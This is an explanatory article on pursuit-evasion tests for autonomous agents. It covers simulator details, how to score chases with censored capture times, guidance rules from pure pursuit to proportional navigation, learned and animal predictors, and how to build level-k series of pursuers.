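# Pursuit tests for autonomous agents: how pursuers of increasing predictive skill are built, what they reveal and how hard they should be

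## What is a pursuit test, and why use one?

A pursuit test measures how an autonomous agent (a drone, a car, a simulated particle) behaves while another agent, the pursuer, tries to catch it. The tester controls the pursuer and makes it more sophisticated step by step. A simple pursuer heads for the agent's current position, a better one aims ahead of the agent, and a still better one has learned its tactics by training against it. The agent under test is usually the evader, the one trying to get away, although some studies swap the roles and grade a pursuer against increasingly elusive evaders.

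Mathematicians and engineers studied chases long before there were learning agents to test. Rufus Isaacs worked on the geometry of chases at the RAND Corporation, with missile guidance as an early application. According to *MatrixWorld* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2023), research on pursuit or evasion alone dates from 1953, and research in which both sides adapt to each other dates from 1994.

### One test from start to finish

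A convenient example is the predator-prey game in the multi-agent particle environment, a simple two-dimensional simulator. Lowe, Wu and colleagues released it alongside a new training algorithm in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017), and the non-profit Farama Foundation maintains the current version. By default, three pursuers chase one evader around two round obstacles for 25 time steps (Farama Foundation, *Simple Tag* documentation).

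The Farama Foundation's *Source code for pettingzoo.mpe.simple_tag.simple_tag* gives the remaining numbers. Every agent starts at rest at a random point in a square that runs from −1 to 1 in each direction. The evader has a top speed of 1.3 and an acceleration of 4.0, while each pursuer has a top speed of 1.0 and an acceleration of 3.0. The agents are discs, with a radius of 0.075 for a pursuer and 0.05 for the evader, so the capture radius, the distance between their centres at which they touch, is 0.125.

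In the copy of the physics code that comes with OpenRL, a reinforcement learning library, each step lasts 0.1 units of time. A step removes a quarter of an agent's velocity and adds the effect of its own push, so $v$ becomes $0.75v + 0.1a$, up to the agent's top speed. If it pushes steadily in one direction, an evader reaches full speed in six steps and a pursuer in seven. Over all 25 steps, the evader can cover about 3.0 units and a pursuer about 2.3. On an open plane, an evader that did not start surrounded could therefore outrun the pursuers, and their skill would hardly matter.

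This is why the game needs a boundary, which it enforces with a penalty that still lets the evader leave. The evader starts losing points 0.9 units from the centre along either axis. The penalty reaches 1 point per step at the edge of the square, then grows exponentially to a cap of 10. Contact with a pursuer also loses the evader 10 points. An evader 1.5 units out loses about 2.7 points a step, so it can do better by leaving the square than by staying inside and being caught. Leaving is then good play under the rules, so a tester who wants a closed arena has to add a rule that ends the chase at the edge.

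Two other defaults matter for a test. First, play continues after contact and the pursuers collect 10 points each time, so the raw score is a count of contacts. An optional setting ends the episode once every evader is in contact with a pursuer, which for a single evader means the first touch. Second, a pursuer observes the evader's position and velocity, while the evader observes only the pursuers' positions. A pursuer can therefore aim ahead from a single observation, but the evader would have to compare successive observations to do the same.

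When the evader is the agent under test, the tester freezes its policy, which is the rule, written or learned, that turns an agent's observations into actions. The tester then draws, say, 1,000 random starts and runs a chase from each one against a simple scripted pursuer, which follows a fixed formula. At every step, each agent observes its surroundings and picks an action, by default a push in one of four directions or no push. The simulator moves the agents and checks the distances between them, and the chase ends at capture or at step 25. The tester then runs the same 1,000 starts with a pursuer that aims ahead, keeping everything else the same. A difference in the results then comes from the pursuer's prediction, not from luckier starting positions.

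The evader usually learns its policy through reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. The pursuer may be learning too. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as an agent interacting with copies or past versions of itself. The term is used more loosely for a chase, because the two roles are unequal. Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as freezing one side's policy while the other side adapts to it, then swapping.

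A training opponent is one the agent meets while its policy is still changing, and a test opponent is used only afterwards, to measure how well the agent performs. The difference matters because an agent can overfit to the opponents it trained with. Lowe and colleagues warned in 2017 that such policies are brittle and may fail when competitors change strategy. A high score against training opponents is therefore weak evidence of how the agent will perform against any other opponent.

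### Why a chase, and what it leaves out

The main reason to use a pursuit test is that the opponent reacts. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz, 2026) contrasts this with drone racing, where the gates stand still or move slowly. An evader that always turns left could pass many fixed obstacle courses but lose to a pursuer that has learned to expect the turn.

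A chase is also easy to score, since distance and time are enough. Running one takes little computing power. Gavin and colleagues trained a pursuer and an evader together in about an hour and 35 minutes on one desktop machine.

The difficulty of a pursuit task is easy to vary. The particle environment has a setting that runs the evader at 50%, 75% or 100% of full speed, and a faster evader is harder to catch. A tester can also change the number of pursuers, the capture radius or the obstacles. The tests described here differ because the tester can hold all of these fixed and vary only how well the pursuer predicts.

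Finally, simple chases have known solutions. On an open plane, an evader that is faster than a lone pursuer can escape by running straight away from it, and the theory of capture gives solutions for some harder cases. A tester can then tell whether a caught evader could have escaped, whereas in most tests of learned agents it is hard to know whether a failure was avoidable.

The evader in a typical chase has no errand to run, no passengers and no bystanders to avoid, so the test cannot show whether it would abandon its job or endanger somebody else to escape. Gavin and colleagues list further limitations of their own study: both drones know each other's state perfectly, the arena has no obstacles, there is only one opponent, and nearly all the numbers come from simulation.

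A pursuit test's score counts only the kinds of harm written into its rules, and the designer has to choose even what a collision does. Sun and colleagues point out that when two drones collide, both crash, whereas a predator survives colliding with its prey. They also complain that popular simulators, including the particle environment's predator-prey game, give no feedback when teammates collide.

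### Scoring a chase

A chase between vehicles can end in more ways than one between particles. In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025) train small quadrotors in a simulated arena of 3.6 by 4.8 by 2.1 metres, where a chase can end in four ways: the pursuer comes within 10 centimetres of the evader (capture), the pursuer leaves the arena, the evader leaves the arena, or the evader is still free after 10 seconds (survival). Other studies also include crashes into the ground or another vehicle.

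The catch rate is the share of chases that end in capture. The remaining chases are harder to interpret. In the study by Gavin and colleagues, the evade rate includes both chases in which the evader stays free for 10 seconds and those in which the pursuer crashes. In their larger arena, 40 metres across, a learned evader had an evade rate of 74.6% against a chaser, a pursuer that heads straight for the evader's current position. The rate was 47.3% against a pursuer with a more advanced guidance rule.

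Most of the evader's apparent success came from the pursuer crashing, which happened in 73.5% of those chases. The evader lasted the full 10 seconds in only 1.1% of them, compared with 20.2% against the more advanced pursuer. It may deserve credit for some of the crashes, because sharp manoeuvres near a boundary are a fair way to escape a pursuer that ignores boundaries, but the crashes are poor evidence of how it would do against a pursuer that takes boundaries into account. In training, the evader got no reward when the pursuer crashed, in order to encourage real evasion, yet the same study's evaluation counts those crashes in its favour.

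In their later study, Gavin and Bronz make the results clearer by separating evasions from crashes. The evade rate counts only chases in which the evader avoids capture for the full 10 seconds, and they report separate rates for crashes of the pursuer alone, the evader alone, and both.

Time to capture needs even more care. Suppose two evaders each face the same pursuer in ten chases, each with a 10-second limit. The pursuer catches evader A twice, after 3 and 5 seconds, and fails in the other eight. It catches evader B all ten times, after 6 seconds on average.

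| Evader | Captures | Average over captures only | Average with survivals counted as 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 10 | 4.0 s | 8.8 s |
| B | 10 of 10 | 6.0 s | 6.0 s |

If the tester drops the chases in which the pursuer fails, the average leaves out A's eight best results, and B looks like the better evader even though the pursuer catches it every time.

Statisticians call the missing observations right-censored, because the tester knows only that capture would have taken longer than 10 seconds. Counting each of them as 10 seconds makes the comparison valid. If $T$ is the time to capture and $\tau$ is the time limit, the result is the average of $\min(T,\tau)$. Medical researchers use the same quantity when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, describe it as average survival up to a specified time, which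 equals the area under the survival curve up to that time. This average depends on the time limit, so results from 10-second and 30-second chases are not comparable.

The uncorrected average is still in use. *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit Using Predictive Spatio-Temporal Observation via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which the pursuers are the side under test, reports capture time over successful chases only. With two pursuers, no obstacles and an evader slightly faster than they are, one scripted method needed 88 steps on average and the new learned method 125.7. The scripted method looks quicker, but it succeeded in 16.67% of chases and the learned one in all of them. With every failure counted at the 300-step limit, the scripted method's average becomes about 265 steps. (To be fair, the study prints the success rates right next to the times, so nobody who reads both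 columns would be fooled.)

Crashes complicate censoring. Both net-drone studies count every crash as 10 seconds, whichever vehicle crashed. That is sensible when the pursuer is under test, since it failed to make a catch. But when the evader is under test, an evader that flies into the ground after two seconds scores the same as one that is never caught.

The effect can be large. In one pairing that Gavin and colleagues report, a scripted evader against the more advanced pursuer in the large arena, the average time to catch is 4.97 seconds, and the evader crashed in 30.2% of chases. Without the 10-second entries, the average for chases that ended in capture is roughly 2.7 seconds. A tester who cares about the evader should count its crashes and exits as failures, at the time they happen, and report them separately from captures.

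### What the pursuer is for

Researchers put pursuers to three different uses, and a single paper often contains more than one of them without marking the change.

A pursuer can serve as a training opponent. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues train each new evader against a collection of earlier pursuers with frozen policies, and each new pursuer against earlier evaders. An agent learns little from an opponent that always wins or never wins, even if that opponent is useful as a test.

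Researchers can also use a chase to compare training algorithms. Lowe and colleagues pitted their new algorithm against an older one in the predator-prey game. Pursuers trained with the new algorithm touched evaders trained with the old one 16.1 times per episode, compared with 10.3 when the algorithms were swapped. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) uses a stricter design, in which every algorithm trains pursuers against the same pretrained evader. The evader doesn't have to resemble anything an agent would meet in use for this comparison to work, and a win shows only that one algorithm produced better pursuers for that evader.

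The remaining use is to judge whether a finished agent is safe. The test evaluates one frozen policy, and the pursuer has to represent something the agent could plausibly face. The pursuer should not have been used in the agent's training, or the test may measure the agent's familiarity with it. The average escape rate is also less informative here, because an agent that escapes 99% of the time may still be unacceptable if its failures share a cause that an attacker could reproduce at will.

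Studies of this last kind are scarce. Sun and colleagues observe that work on multi-agent reinforcement learning rarely reports safety performance. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues come fairly close. They flew finished controllers on real quadrotors, without further training, in 42 flights against scripted, learned and manually controlled opponents. But they were testing whether skills learned in simulation carry over to hardware, not whether an evader is ready for use outside the laboratory.

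## How does a pursuer predict where its target will go?

The chaser heads for its target's current position and predicts nothing. Engineers call this rule pure pursuit. Each more advanced rule adds an assumption about what the target will do next.

A single chase is enough to compare them. The pursuer starts at (0, 0) and has a speed of 2. The evader starts at (10, 0) and has velocity (0, 1), a speed of 1 straight up the page. To begin with, both can turn instantly, the plane has no walls, and capture means the two points meet.

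### Pure pursuit

The chaser sets off to the right, then turns upwards as the evader moves up, so that it always points at the evader. By the end it is almost directly behind the evader and closes the gap at a speed of only about 2 − 1 = 1.

The length of this chase has a neat derivation. Let $r$ be the distance between the two, $s$ the pursuer's speed, $v$ the evader's speed, and $\theta$ the angle between the evader's direction of travel and the line from pursuer to evader. The distance $r$ changes at the rate $v\cos\theta - s$. The evader's lead along its own direction of travel, $r\cos\theta$, changes at the rate $v - s\cos\theta$. Multiplying the first by $s$ and the second by $v$ and adding them makes the cosines cancel:

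$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(s\,r + v\,r\cos\theta\right) = -(s^2 - v^2)$$

The quantity in brackets starts at 2 × 10 + 0 = 20, falls by 3 every time unit and reaches zero at capture. The chaser therefore needs 20/3 ≈ 6.67 time units.

An evader can exploit a rule this simple. *Pure Pursuit with an Effector* cites a proof by Gard that, at equal speeds, an evader can lead a pure pursuer to any point while keeping a chosen minimum distance from it. An agent that survives an equally fast pure pursuer may therefore have learned little more than how to lead it around the arena.

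### Interception and partial leading

An interceptor assumes that the target will keep its present velocity, and heads for the point where the two can meet. Let $\mathbf{d}$ be the vector from pursuer to evader and $\mathbf{v}$ the evader's velocity. After a time $t$ the evader will be at $\mathbf{d} + \mathbf{v}t$ relative to the pursuer's starting point, and the pursuer can have travelled a distance $st$. The meeting time is the solution of

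$$|\mathbf{d} + \mathbf{v}t| = st$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $t$. If the pursuer is faster than the evader, the equation has exactly one positive solution, so a meeting point always exists. If the pursuer is slower, there may be no meeting point.

In the example, 100 + t² = 4t², so $t$ is 5.77 and the meeting point is (10, 5.77). The pursuer gets there by flying 30 degrees above the horizontal, and takes about 13% less time than the chaser. Its upward speed is 1, the same as the evader's, so the line from pursuer to evader, called the line of sight, stays horizontal as it gets shorter. For the same reason, sailors know that a ship that comes closer without changing its bearing is on a collision course.

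A pursuer can also hedge by leading the evader only partially, such as by aiming at a point partway between the evader and the computed meeting point. If the pursuer in the example always aims halfway, it catches the evader in just under 6.0 time units. This gives more than three-quarters of the time saving from full leading, and leaves the pursuer less exposed if the evader turns. *Partial Leading in Pursuit and Evasion Games* (Arney and Peterson, 2010) presents a simulator for exploring how far ahead a pursuer should aim when it can make reasonable assumptions about the evader's path.

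### What a feint can do

Now let the evader hold its course until time 2 and then reverse, moving down the page at the same speed.

| Pursuer | Capture if the evader holds its course | Capture if the evader reverses at time 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chaser | 6.67 | 5.64 |
| Interceptor that re-aims continuously | 5.77 | 5.77 |
| Interceptor that reacts to the turn 1 time unit late | 5.77 | 6.74 |
| Interceptor committed to the first meeting point | 5.77 | none: arrives about 7.5 units away |

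The second row may be surprising, since the interceptor's assumption was false. At time 2 the interceptor is at (3.46, 2) and the evader is at (10, 2). The line of sight is still horizontal, so the rest of the chase mirrors what the interceptor predicted. The interceptor turns to 30 degrees below the horizontal and closes the remaining 6.54 units as fast as before.

The committed interceptor reaches (10, 5.77) on schedule, but by then the evader is at (10, −1.77). This interceptor made the same initial prediction as the other interceptor and differs only in never revising it.

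The chaser does best here because it was lagging below the evader when the evader turned, so the reversal brought the evader back towards it. Prediction made capture 0.89 time units faster against the steady evader but 0.13 slower against this one, a hint that better prediction doesn't necessarily make a pursuer harder to escape.

A change of direction, then, does little harm to a pursuer that can answer it at once. Feints work through delay, inertia and commitment.

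The timing of the feint matters a great deal when the pursuer takes a time $\tau$ to react. If the evader reverses exactly $\tau$ before the planned meeting, the pursuer reaches the meeting point before it can respond. The evader is then $2v\tau$ away, because it has travelled $v\tau$ in the new direction instead of $v\tau$ in the old one. In the example, a delay of 0.5 leaves a gap of 1 unit. Turning earlier gives the pursuer time to correct its course, while turning later leaves the evader too close to the meeting point. Whether a gap of 1 unit is enough to escape depends on the capture radius and on how quickly the pursuer can come round for a second attempt.

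Inertia has a similar effect even when the pursuer notices the turn immediately. In the particle environment's predator-prey game, a pursuer moving at full speed that pushes the other way needs three steps before it starts to move backwards, and nine of the game's 25 steps to reach full speed in the new direction.

The method of capture can commit a pursuer to its prediction, because a net can't be re-aimed once it has been launched. The interceptor drone in *Towards Safe Mid-Air Drone Interception* (Pliska, Vrba and colleagues, 2024) carries a net hung beneath it instead of a net launcher, partly because a launcher allows only a few attempts.

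### Proportional navigation

Solving for the meeting point again and again requires the target's distance and velocity at every moment. Proportional navigation reaches the same course by a simpler route. On a collision course the line of sight does not rotate, so the pursuer measures how fast the line is rotating and turns in proportion, until the rotation stops. In the form that Pliska and colleagues give, the commanded sideways acceleration is

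$$a = G \, v_c \, \dot\lambda$$

where $G$ is a gain that the designer chooses, $v_c$ is the closing speed, and $\dot\lambda$ is the rotation rate of the line of sight.

Suppose the pursuer in the example starts by heading straight for the evader. The evader's sideways speed of 1 across a distance of 10 rotates the line of sight at 0.1 radians per time unit. The closing speed is 2, so a gain of 3 gives a command of 3 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.6, which turns a pursuer moving at speed 2 by about 17 degrees per time unit. As the pursuer turns, its upward speed grows and the rotation slows. The command falls to zero when the upward speeds match, which puts the pursuer on the interceptor's course without calculating where the two will meet.

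If the evader reverses at time 2, when the pursuer is already on that course, their sideways speeds add instead of cancelling. The line of sight begins to rotate at about 0.31 radians per time unit, three times as fast as at the start, and the pursuer turns sharply to follow.

Some form of the rule has been standard in missile guidance since at least 1956, according to *Toward Increased Airspace Safety* (2021), a thesis on guiding drones towards flying objects. An earlier idea was to hold the bearing to the target exactly constant, but that requires instantaneous corrections, which a missile cannot make. Turning in proportion to the bearing's rotation avoids this problem.

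The formula contains no forecast of the target's acceleration, so the pursuer responds to whatever rotation it sees. But the guarantee of a minimal miss distance holds only for a target that flies straight, since a turning target keeps producing new rotation for the pursuer to remove. Two different descriptions of the rule's assumptions are therefore both fair. The thesis describes it as optimal in the absence of control lag while assuming very little about the target's acceleration, and Pliska and colleagues derive a version of it by assuming that the target flies at constant velocity. Broekers (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Guidance and Control for Aerial-to-Aerial Pest Interception*, adds the practical conditions that the measurements must be accurate and the vehicle must produce the commanded acceleration without delay.

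### The fast-response variant for drones

Proportional navigation gives a pursuer almost no command to turn back after a near miss. The line of sight stays still when the two vehicles fly directly apart along the lines of their collision course, just as it does when they approach. A pursuer that has just missed therefore sees almost no rotation and flies on. This hardly matters for a missile, which has no second chance, but a drone with a net could otherwise turn and try again.

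One remedy is for the pursuer to accelerate so that it reduces the predicted miss. Let $\Delta p$ and $\Delta v$ be the target's position and velocity relative to the pursuer, and let $t_{go}$ be the estimated time to contact, which is the distance divided by the relative speed. The predicted miss is $\Delta p + \Delta v\,t_{go}$, the target's relative position at that time if neither vehicle changes velocity. Pliska and colleagues found this version accurate but slow to start, and it hardly responds when the two velocities are nearly equal.

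Their own rule, Fast Response Proportional Navigation, adds a direct pull towards the target:

$$a = G\left((1-W)\,\frac{\Delta p + \Delta v\,t_{go}}{t_{go}^2} + W\,\Delta p\right)$$

The weight $W$ that worked best for them was only 0.051, but its effect depends on distance. At the start of the worked chase, the pursuer is heading straight for the evader. With those velocities, and units of metres and seconds, the direct pull is more than twice as strong as the predictive term at a distance of 10 metres. At 1 metre, the predictive term is about 43 times as strong as the pull. The pursuer therefore behaves roughly like a chaser at long range and like an interceptor close up. This is the "more advanced guidance rule" that Gavin and colleagues used against their learned evader.

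Pliska and colleagues compared the rules in simulation, testing the pursuer against targets that flew 100 fixed paths without reacting to it. They simulated each path for 100 seconds from each of five pursuer starting points, and counted how many times the target passed through a circle of 2-metre radius that represented the net.

| Rule | Paths with at least one interception | Average interceptions per chase | Average time to first interception |
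|---|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit | 72% | 4.4 | 32.2 s |
| Predicted-miss rule | 95% | 12.7 | 19.7 s |
| General proportional navigation, tuned | 100% | 17.6 | 8.2 s |
| Planner with a constant-acceleration forecast | 98% | 16.6 | 12.0 s |
| Fast Response Proportional Navigation | 100% | 24.4 | 5.9 s |

General proportional navigation is an earlier attempt by other researchers to fix the same flaw. With its originally published settings, it took 21.4 seconds to make a first interception. Tuning alone cut that to 8.2 seconds, a larger improvement than switching from the tuned version to the new rule. A tester who reuses a scripted pursuer from another study without retuning it may therefore get a much weaker opponent than expected.

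### Forecasts from a model

All the formulas so far predict at most a straight path for the target. A pursuer can instead use a dynamics model, a set of equations for how the target moves, to compute the target's future path.

The planner in the table works this way. It extrapolates the target's path by assuming constant acceleration, looks 40 steps of 0.2 seconds ahead, and picks the sequence of accelerations that keeps the predicted distance small without using too much effort. Despite its longer forecast it did worse than the fast-response formula. Pliska and colleagues suspect the objective: a planner rewarded for being near the target can settle in close behind it without making a lunge. (They could not tune the planner by the automatic search that they used for the formulas, so the comparison is a little unfair to it.)

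A pursuer in orbit needs a model of how its target moves, because a spacecraft with its engines off does not move in a straight line relative to its neighbours. *Where Planning Changes the Outcome of Orbital Games* (Eddy, Al-Husseini and Kochenderfer, 2026) simulates chases between spacecraft, with different rules for both the pursuer and the evader, using the standard linear equations for relative motion near a circular orbit. Under those equations, a spacecraft that starts at rest relative to a reference point on a 90-minute orbit, 1 kilometre above it, rises another 0.7 kilometres and falls 0.33 kilometres behind in ten minutes. A pursuer that assumed constant velocity would expect it not to have moved.

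However, the equations do not determine what the other pilot will do. When a spacecraft in these simulations has to estimate its opponent's state from sensors, its filter treats the opponent's thrust as unknown, with an average of zero and a spread set by the opponent's thrust limit. Like the interceptor, the filter assumes the target will coast, but it predicts an orbital path instead of a straight line. It also tracks the uncertainty in that prediction, which grows with every step since the last measurement.

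Measurement errors limit every forecast, because an error in the target's estimated velocity causes an error in its predicted position that grows in proportion to how far ahead the pursuer looks. Pliska and colleagues tried several filters on simulated laser scans of a manoeuvring target. When the interceptor was manoeuvring too, even the best filter misjudged the target's velocity by about 0.54 metres per second, which adds up to more than a metre over two seconds. In a simulation of their whole system, including detection and tracking, the target passed an average of 0.73 metres from the centre of the net when the pursuer used the fast-response rule, compared with 0.16 metres when the pursuer had perfect information. The full simulation used a different flight path, so the sensors may not account for the whole difference.

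### Learned forecasts

Designers can also train a neural network on examples to predict the target's path. *Nonlinear Model Based Guidance with Deep Learning Based Target Trajectory Prediction* (2021) argued for a separate learned predictor on the grounds that proportional navigation and methods derived from it do not explicitly predict the target's path, and that a forecast helps most when an agile target is close.

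Many recent pursuers have no separate predictor. A single trained policy turns observations into commands, and any anticipation is implicit in what it has learned. The policies that Sánchez Roncero and colleagues trained, for instance, receive the opponent's current relative position and velocity but no record of its earlier movements. The interceptor in *Learning Agile Intruder Interception using Differentiable Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026) receives only its own state and the direction to the intruder, not the distance. It trained on intruders flying at constant speed, which the paper describes as unrepresentative of an adversary. Training on such targets builds in an assumption about how targets move, much as an engineer's formula does, but the assumption is harder to see in a trained policy.

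Broekers, who also tested the pursuer, trained policies to intercept moths whose flights had been recorded with no drone disturbing them. The best policy made its first interception after a median of 0.85 seconds, compared with 1.90 for Fast Response Proportional Navigation. Giving the policy a short history of observations helped only by filtering out noise, but letting it command the motors directly, rather than specify an acceleration, cut the median time by about 41%. By that figure, more than half of the learned policy's advantage over the formula came from finer control of the vehicle rather than better prediction of where moths go.

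### Does the pursuer have grounds for a prediction?

In his 1965 book on differential games, quoted by Arney and Peterson, Isaacs excludes predictive tactics from the optimal strategy because the pursuer "has no grounds for his prediction". An evader that can turn at any time need not keep its present velocity. If it is also playing optimally, the pursuer should base its decisions on the current state of the game and on what the evader could do from there, not on an extrapolation of the evader's current motion.

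In the worked chase, the evader's best move on an open plane is to run directly away from the pursuer. It then survives for 10 time units, instead of the 5.77 or 6.67 it got by running sideways. The meeting point now lies straight ahead, so the interceptor follows the same path as the chaser and gains nothing from predicting. It beat the chaser earlier only because the evader made the mistake of running sideways.

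Prediction did not weaken the guarantee either. Whatever the evader does, a chaser and an interceptor that re-aims instantly both close the distance at a rate of at least 2 − 1 = 1, so both are sure to catch it within 10 time units. Isaacs's objection matters once the pursuer has to act on a forecast it cannot revise, as the committed interceptor did.

Arney and Peterson reply that many pursuers do have grounds for predicting where their target will go. A defender in American football knows that the player with the ball is heading for the end zone. If a target has a destination or a habit, a pursuer can use it to predict part of the target's path. The net-carrying drones that Gavin and Bronz trained, for example, came to anticipate that the evader would turn away from the edge of the arena, and caught it as it turned.

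These positions are compatible, because Isaacs describes the best possible evader, while Arney and Peterson describe the evaders that pursuers usually meet. An agent under test is unlikely to be the best possible evader. It may well have habits that a predicting pursuer can expose but a chaser cannot.

### How animals do it

Predators face the same delays as machines, and biologists have worked out in detail some of the rules that predators follow. All of this work is about the predator's side of the chase.

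Martin, Sparks and colleagues (2024), in *Fish couple forecasting with feedback control to chase and capture moving prey*, projected a moving dot above rainbow trout in a flow tank and made it change direction suddenly when it was close. The fish came within 1.5 centimetres of the dot in about 92% of 112 trials, although they took about 42 milliseconds to react. They then simulated a fish that used proportional navigation with the same delay, from the same starting positions. No gain setting matched the real fish. With a low gain, the simulated fish responded too weakly to the turn, and with a high gain it overcorrected and lost control.

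A different rule did match, in which the simulated fish extrapolated the dot's motion in a straight line, predicted its own movement separately, and steered by the angle between its heading and the dot. The forecast worked best when it reached about 42 milliseconds ahead, the length of the delay. The trout seem to predict where the prey is *now*, since what they see is slightly out of date, and then chase that position. This makes them closer to a chaser without lag than to an interceptor.

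Larval zebrafish swim in short bursts and predict their prey's position about one burst ahead. In *Elements of a stochastic 3D prediction engine in larval zebrafish prey capture*, Bolton, Haesemeyer and colleagues (2019) recorded 46 larvae hunting single-celled prey. The size and direction of each burst depended on the prey's position plus its velocity multiplied by the duration of a typical burst, about 176 milliseconds. Hunts that ended in a strike took five bursts on average. The fish commits to each prediction for one burst before making a new one, so a wrong prediction delays it by a fraction of a second.

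Monkeys look further ahead. In *The neural basis of predictive pursuit*, Yoo, Tu and colleagues trained three macaques to chase computer-controlled prey on a screen with a joystick. The monkeys aimed at where the prey was likely to be roughly three-quarters of a second later. For two of the three, the best-fitting model extrapolated the prey's position, velocity and acceleration, but left out the prey's steering away from the walls and the monkey. The monkeys still caught the prey in over 95% of trials, helped by an avatar that was faster than the prey. A level-k pursuer differs from all these pursuers because it takes the evader's response into account, learning its tactics by training against an evader that reacts.

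## How is a series of increasingly sophisticated pursuers built?

The arcade game *Pac-Man* contains a small pursuit test in which the player is the evader. Birch explains in *Understanding Pac-Man Ghost Behavior* that all the ghosts move through the maze the same way, deciding one tile ahead, and behave differently because each chooses its target tile differently. The red ghost, Blinky, is a chaser that heads for Pac-Man's own tile. The pink ghost, Pinky, heads for a tile four ahead of Pac-Man in the direction he is facing. As a result, according to the website Perfect Pac-Man, Blinky tends to chase from behind and Pinky tends to ambush from the front.

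Pinky's lead is always four tiles, which is too much at close range. If Pac-Man heads straight for Pinky from three tiles away, the target is one tile behind the ghost, which may then turn into a side passage. Because of a bug, when Pac-Man moves up, the target shifts four tiles left as well as four up (Jamey Pittman, *The Pac-Man Dossier*, 2009). A tester who wrote such a pursuer believing it always aimed straight ahead would misread every chase in which the evader ran up the screen.

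### Five ways to make a pursuer harder to escape

Blinky and Pinky differ in predictive skill. A designer can also make a pursuer faster or more agile, give it more information, add teammates and coordinate them, or let it adapt to the agent it is chasing. The designer can retrain the pursuer against the agent between chases, or the pursuer can adapt during a chase. For example, some of the planning programs that Schwartz, Newbury and colleagues (2025) tested in *POSGGym* start with a list of policies the opponent might be using and update the probability of each one during the game.

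If a tester replaces a slow chaser with a fast interceptor and the catch rate goes up, it is hard to tell whether speed or interception caused the increase. The worked chase from the previous section shows why. The evader starts 10 units away and crosses at a speed of 1. A chaser with speed $s$ catches it after $10s/(s^2-1)$ time units, and an interceptor with the same speed catches it after $10/\sqrt{s^2-1}$.

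| Pursuer's speed | Chaser | Interceptor | Time saved by predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 27.3 | 15.1 | 45% |
| 2 | 6.67 | 5.77 | 13% |
| 2.2 | 5.73 | 5.10 | 11% |
| 4 | 2.67 | 2.58 | 3% |

A chaser with a speed of 2.19 would match the interceptor with a speed of 2, so in this chase a 9% increase in speed helps as much as perfect interception. A tester who changes both at once can't tell which caused the improvement.

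The table also shows that the value of prediction depends on how fast the pursuer is relative to the evader. A tester who used only a pursuer four times as fast as the evader would conclude that prediction hardly matters, which is true at that speed but badly wrong at 1.2 times the evader's speed. The whole series is therefore worth running at a second speed.

Raising the pursuers' speed limit, giving them more information or adding more pursuers should not make them weaker if they play as well as possible. A faster pursuer can still move slowly, a better-informed one can ignore the extra information, and an additional one can usually keep out of the way. A particular trained policy may still get worse, however. This argument does not apply to replacing one prediction rule with another, because an interceptor cannot go back to chasing unless its designer gave it that option.

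### A scale of speed

Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, provides a clean example of a capability scale. The agents under test are three pursuers, and the evader follows a fixed formula in a flat world whose opposite edges join, so it has no corners. The evader picks the heading $\theta_e$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{r_i}\cos(\theta_e - \theta_i)$$

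Here $r_i$ and $\theta_i$ are the distance and direction to pursuer $i$. The evader runs directly away from a single pursuer. When there are several, it heads for a wide gap between them, giving the most weight to the nearest pursuers. If three pursuers are evenly spaced around it at the same distance, the sum is zero in every direction, so the formula favours none.

Grupen lowered the pursuers' speed from 1.2 to 0.4 times the evader's speed, in steps of 0.1. At each step he tested four kinds of team over 100 chases, and repeated this with five random seeds. Slower pursuers have a harder task, so each team's result is the speed at which it stops succeeding.

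| Team of three pursuers | How its members work together | Result as speed falls |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Each chases alone | Drops off at 1.0 |
| Learned, teammates hidden | Fixed roles, such as always approaching from the left | Fails from about 0.8 |
| Pincer (scripted) | Surround the evader, using knowledge of its formula | Fails from about 0.8 |
| Learned, teammates visible | Adjust to one another during the chase | Still succeeds at 0.5 |

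The number of pursuers, the evader and the arena stay the same throughout, and anyone can reproduce a given speed. The two learned teams can also be compared separately to see the effect of information. Both were trained the same way, except that one could not see its teammates, and that team stopped succeeding at a much higher speed.

The figure of 0.5 applies only to this evader. A learned team can discover the weakness in the formula, as the designer of the pincer did, and a less predictable evader might escape from the same pursuers. To test an evader, a designer would instead make the pursuers faster at each step.

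### The level-k construction

There is no equivalent of a speedometer for prediction. One substitute is to count steps of reasoning about the opponent, an idea from behavioural game theory, which studies how people actually play games. The basic construction has four steps:

1. Fix a simple level-0 opponent, such as one that moves at random or a chaser.
2. Train a policy for the other side to do as well as possible against it. This is a best response, and it becomes level 1.
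3. Freeze the level-1 policy.
4. Train a level-2 policy against it, freeze that one, and repeat.

If $J(\pi, \pi')$ is the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns against opponent $\pi'$, each new level is approximately

$$\pi_k = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \pi_{k-1})$$

Each policy is only an approximate best response to the one before it because reinforcement learning may not find the best policy. If the series starts with a chaser, the level-1 evader might learn to lead the chaser around in circles. The level-2 pursuer would then learn to cut across the circle, and the level-3 evader would learn to turn back when the pursuer cuts across.

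*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways to train a series of agents in which each level learns to play with the level below. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see every hand but their own. In sequential training, each level trained for 24 hours before the next one started. In synchronous training, all the levels trained together for 24 hours, and each regularly received the latest version of the level below.

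Players trained sequentially overfitted to the one fixed partner they had practised with. Synchronous training reduced this overfitting because the partner kept changing. In a chase, the equivalent would be a pursuer that had memorised the turn one frozen evader makes most often. But synchronous training makes the levels less exact, because a level-2 pursuer trains against many unfinished versions of the level-1 evader.

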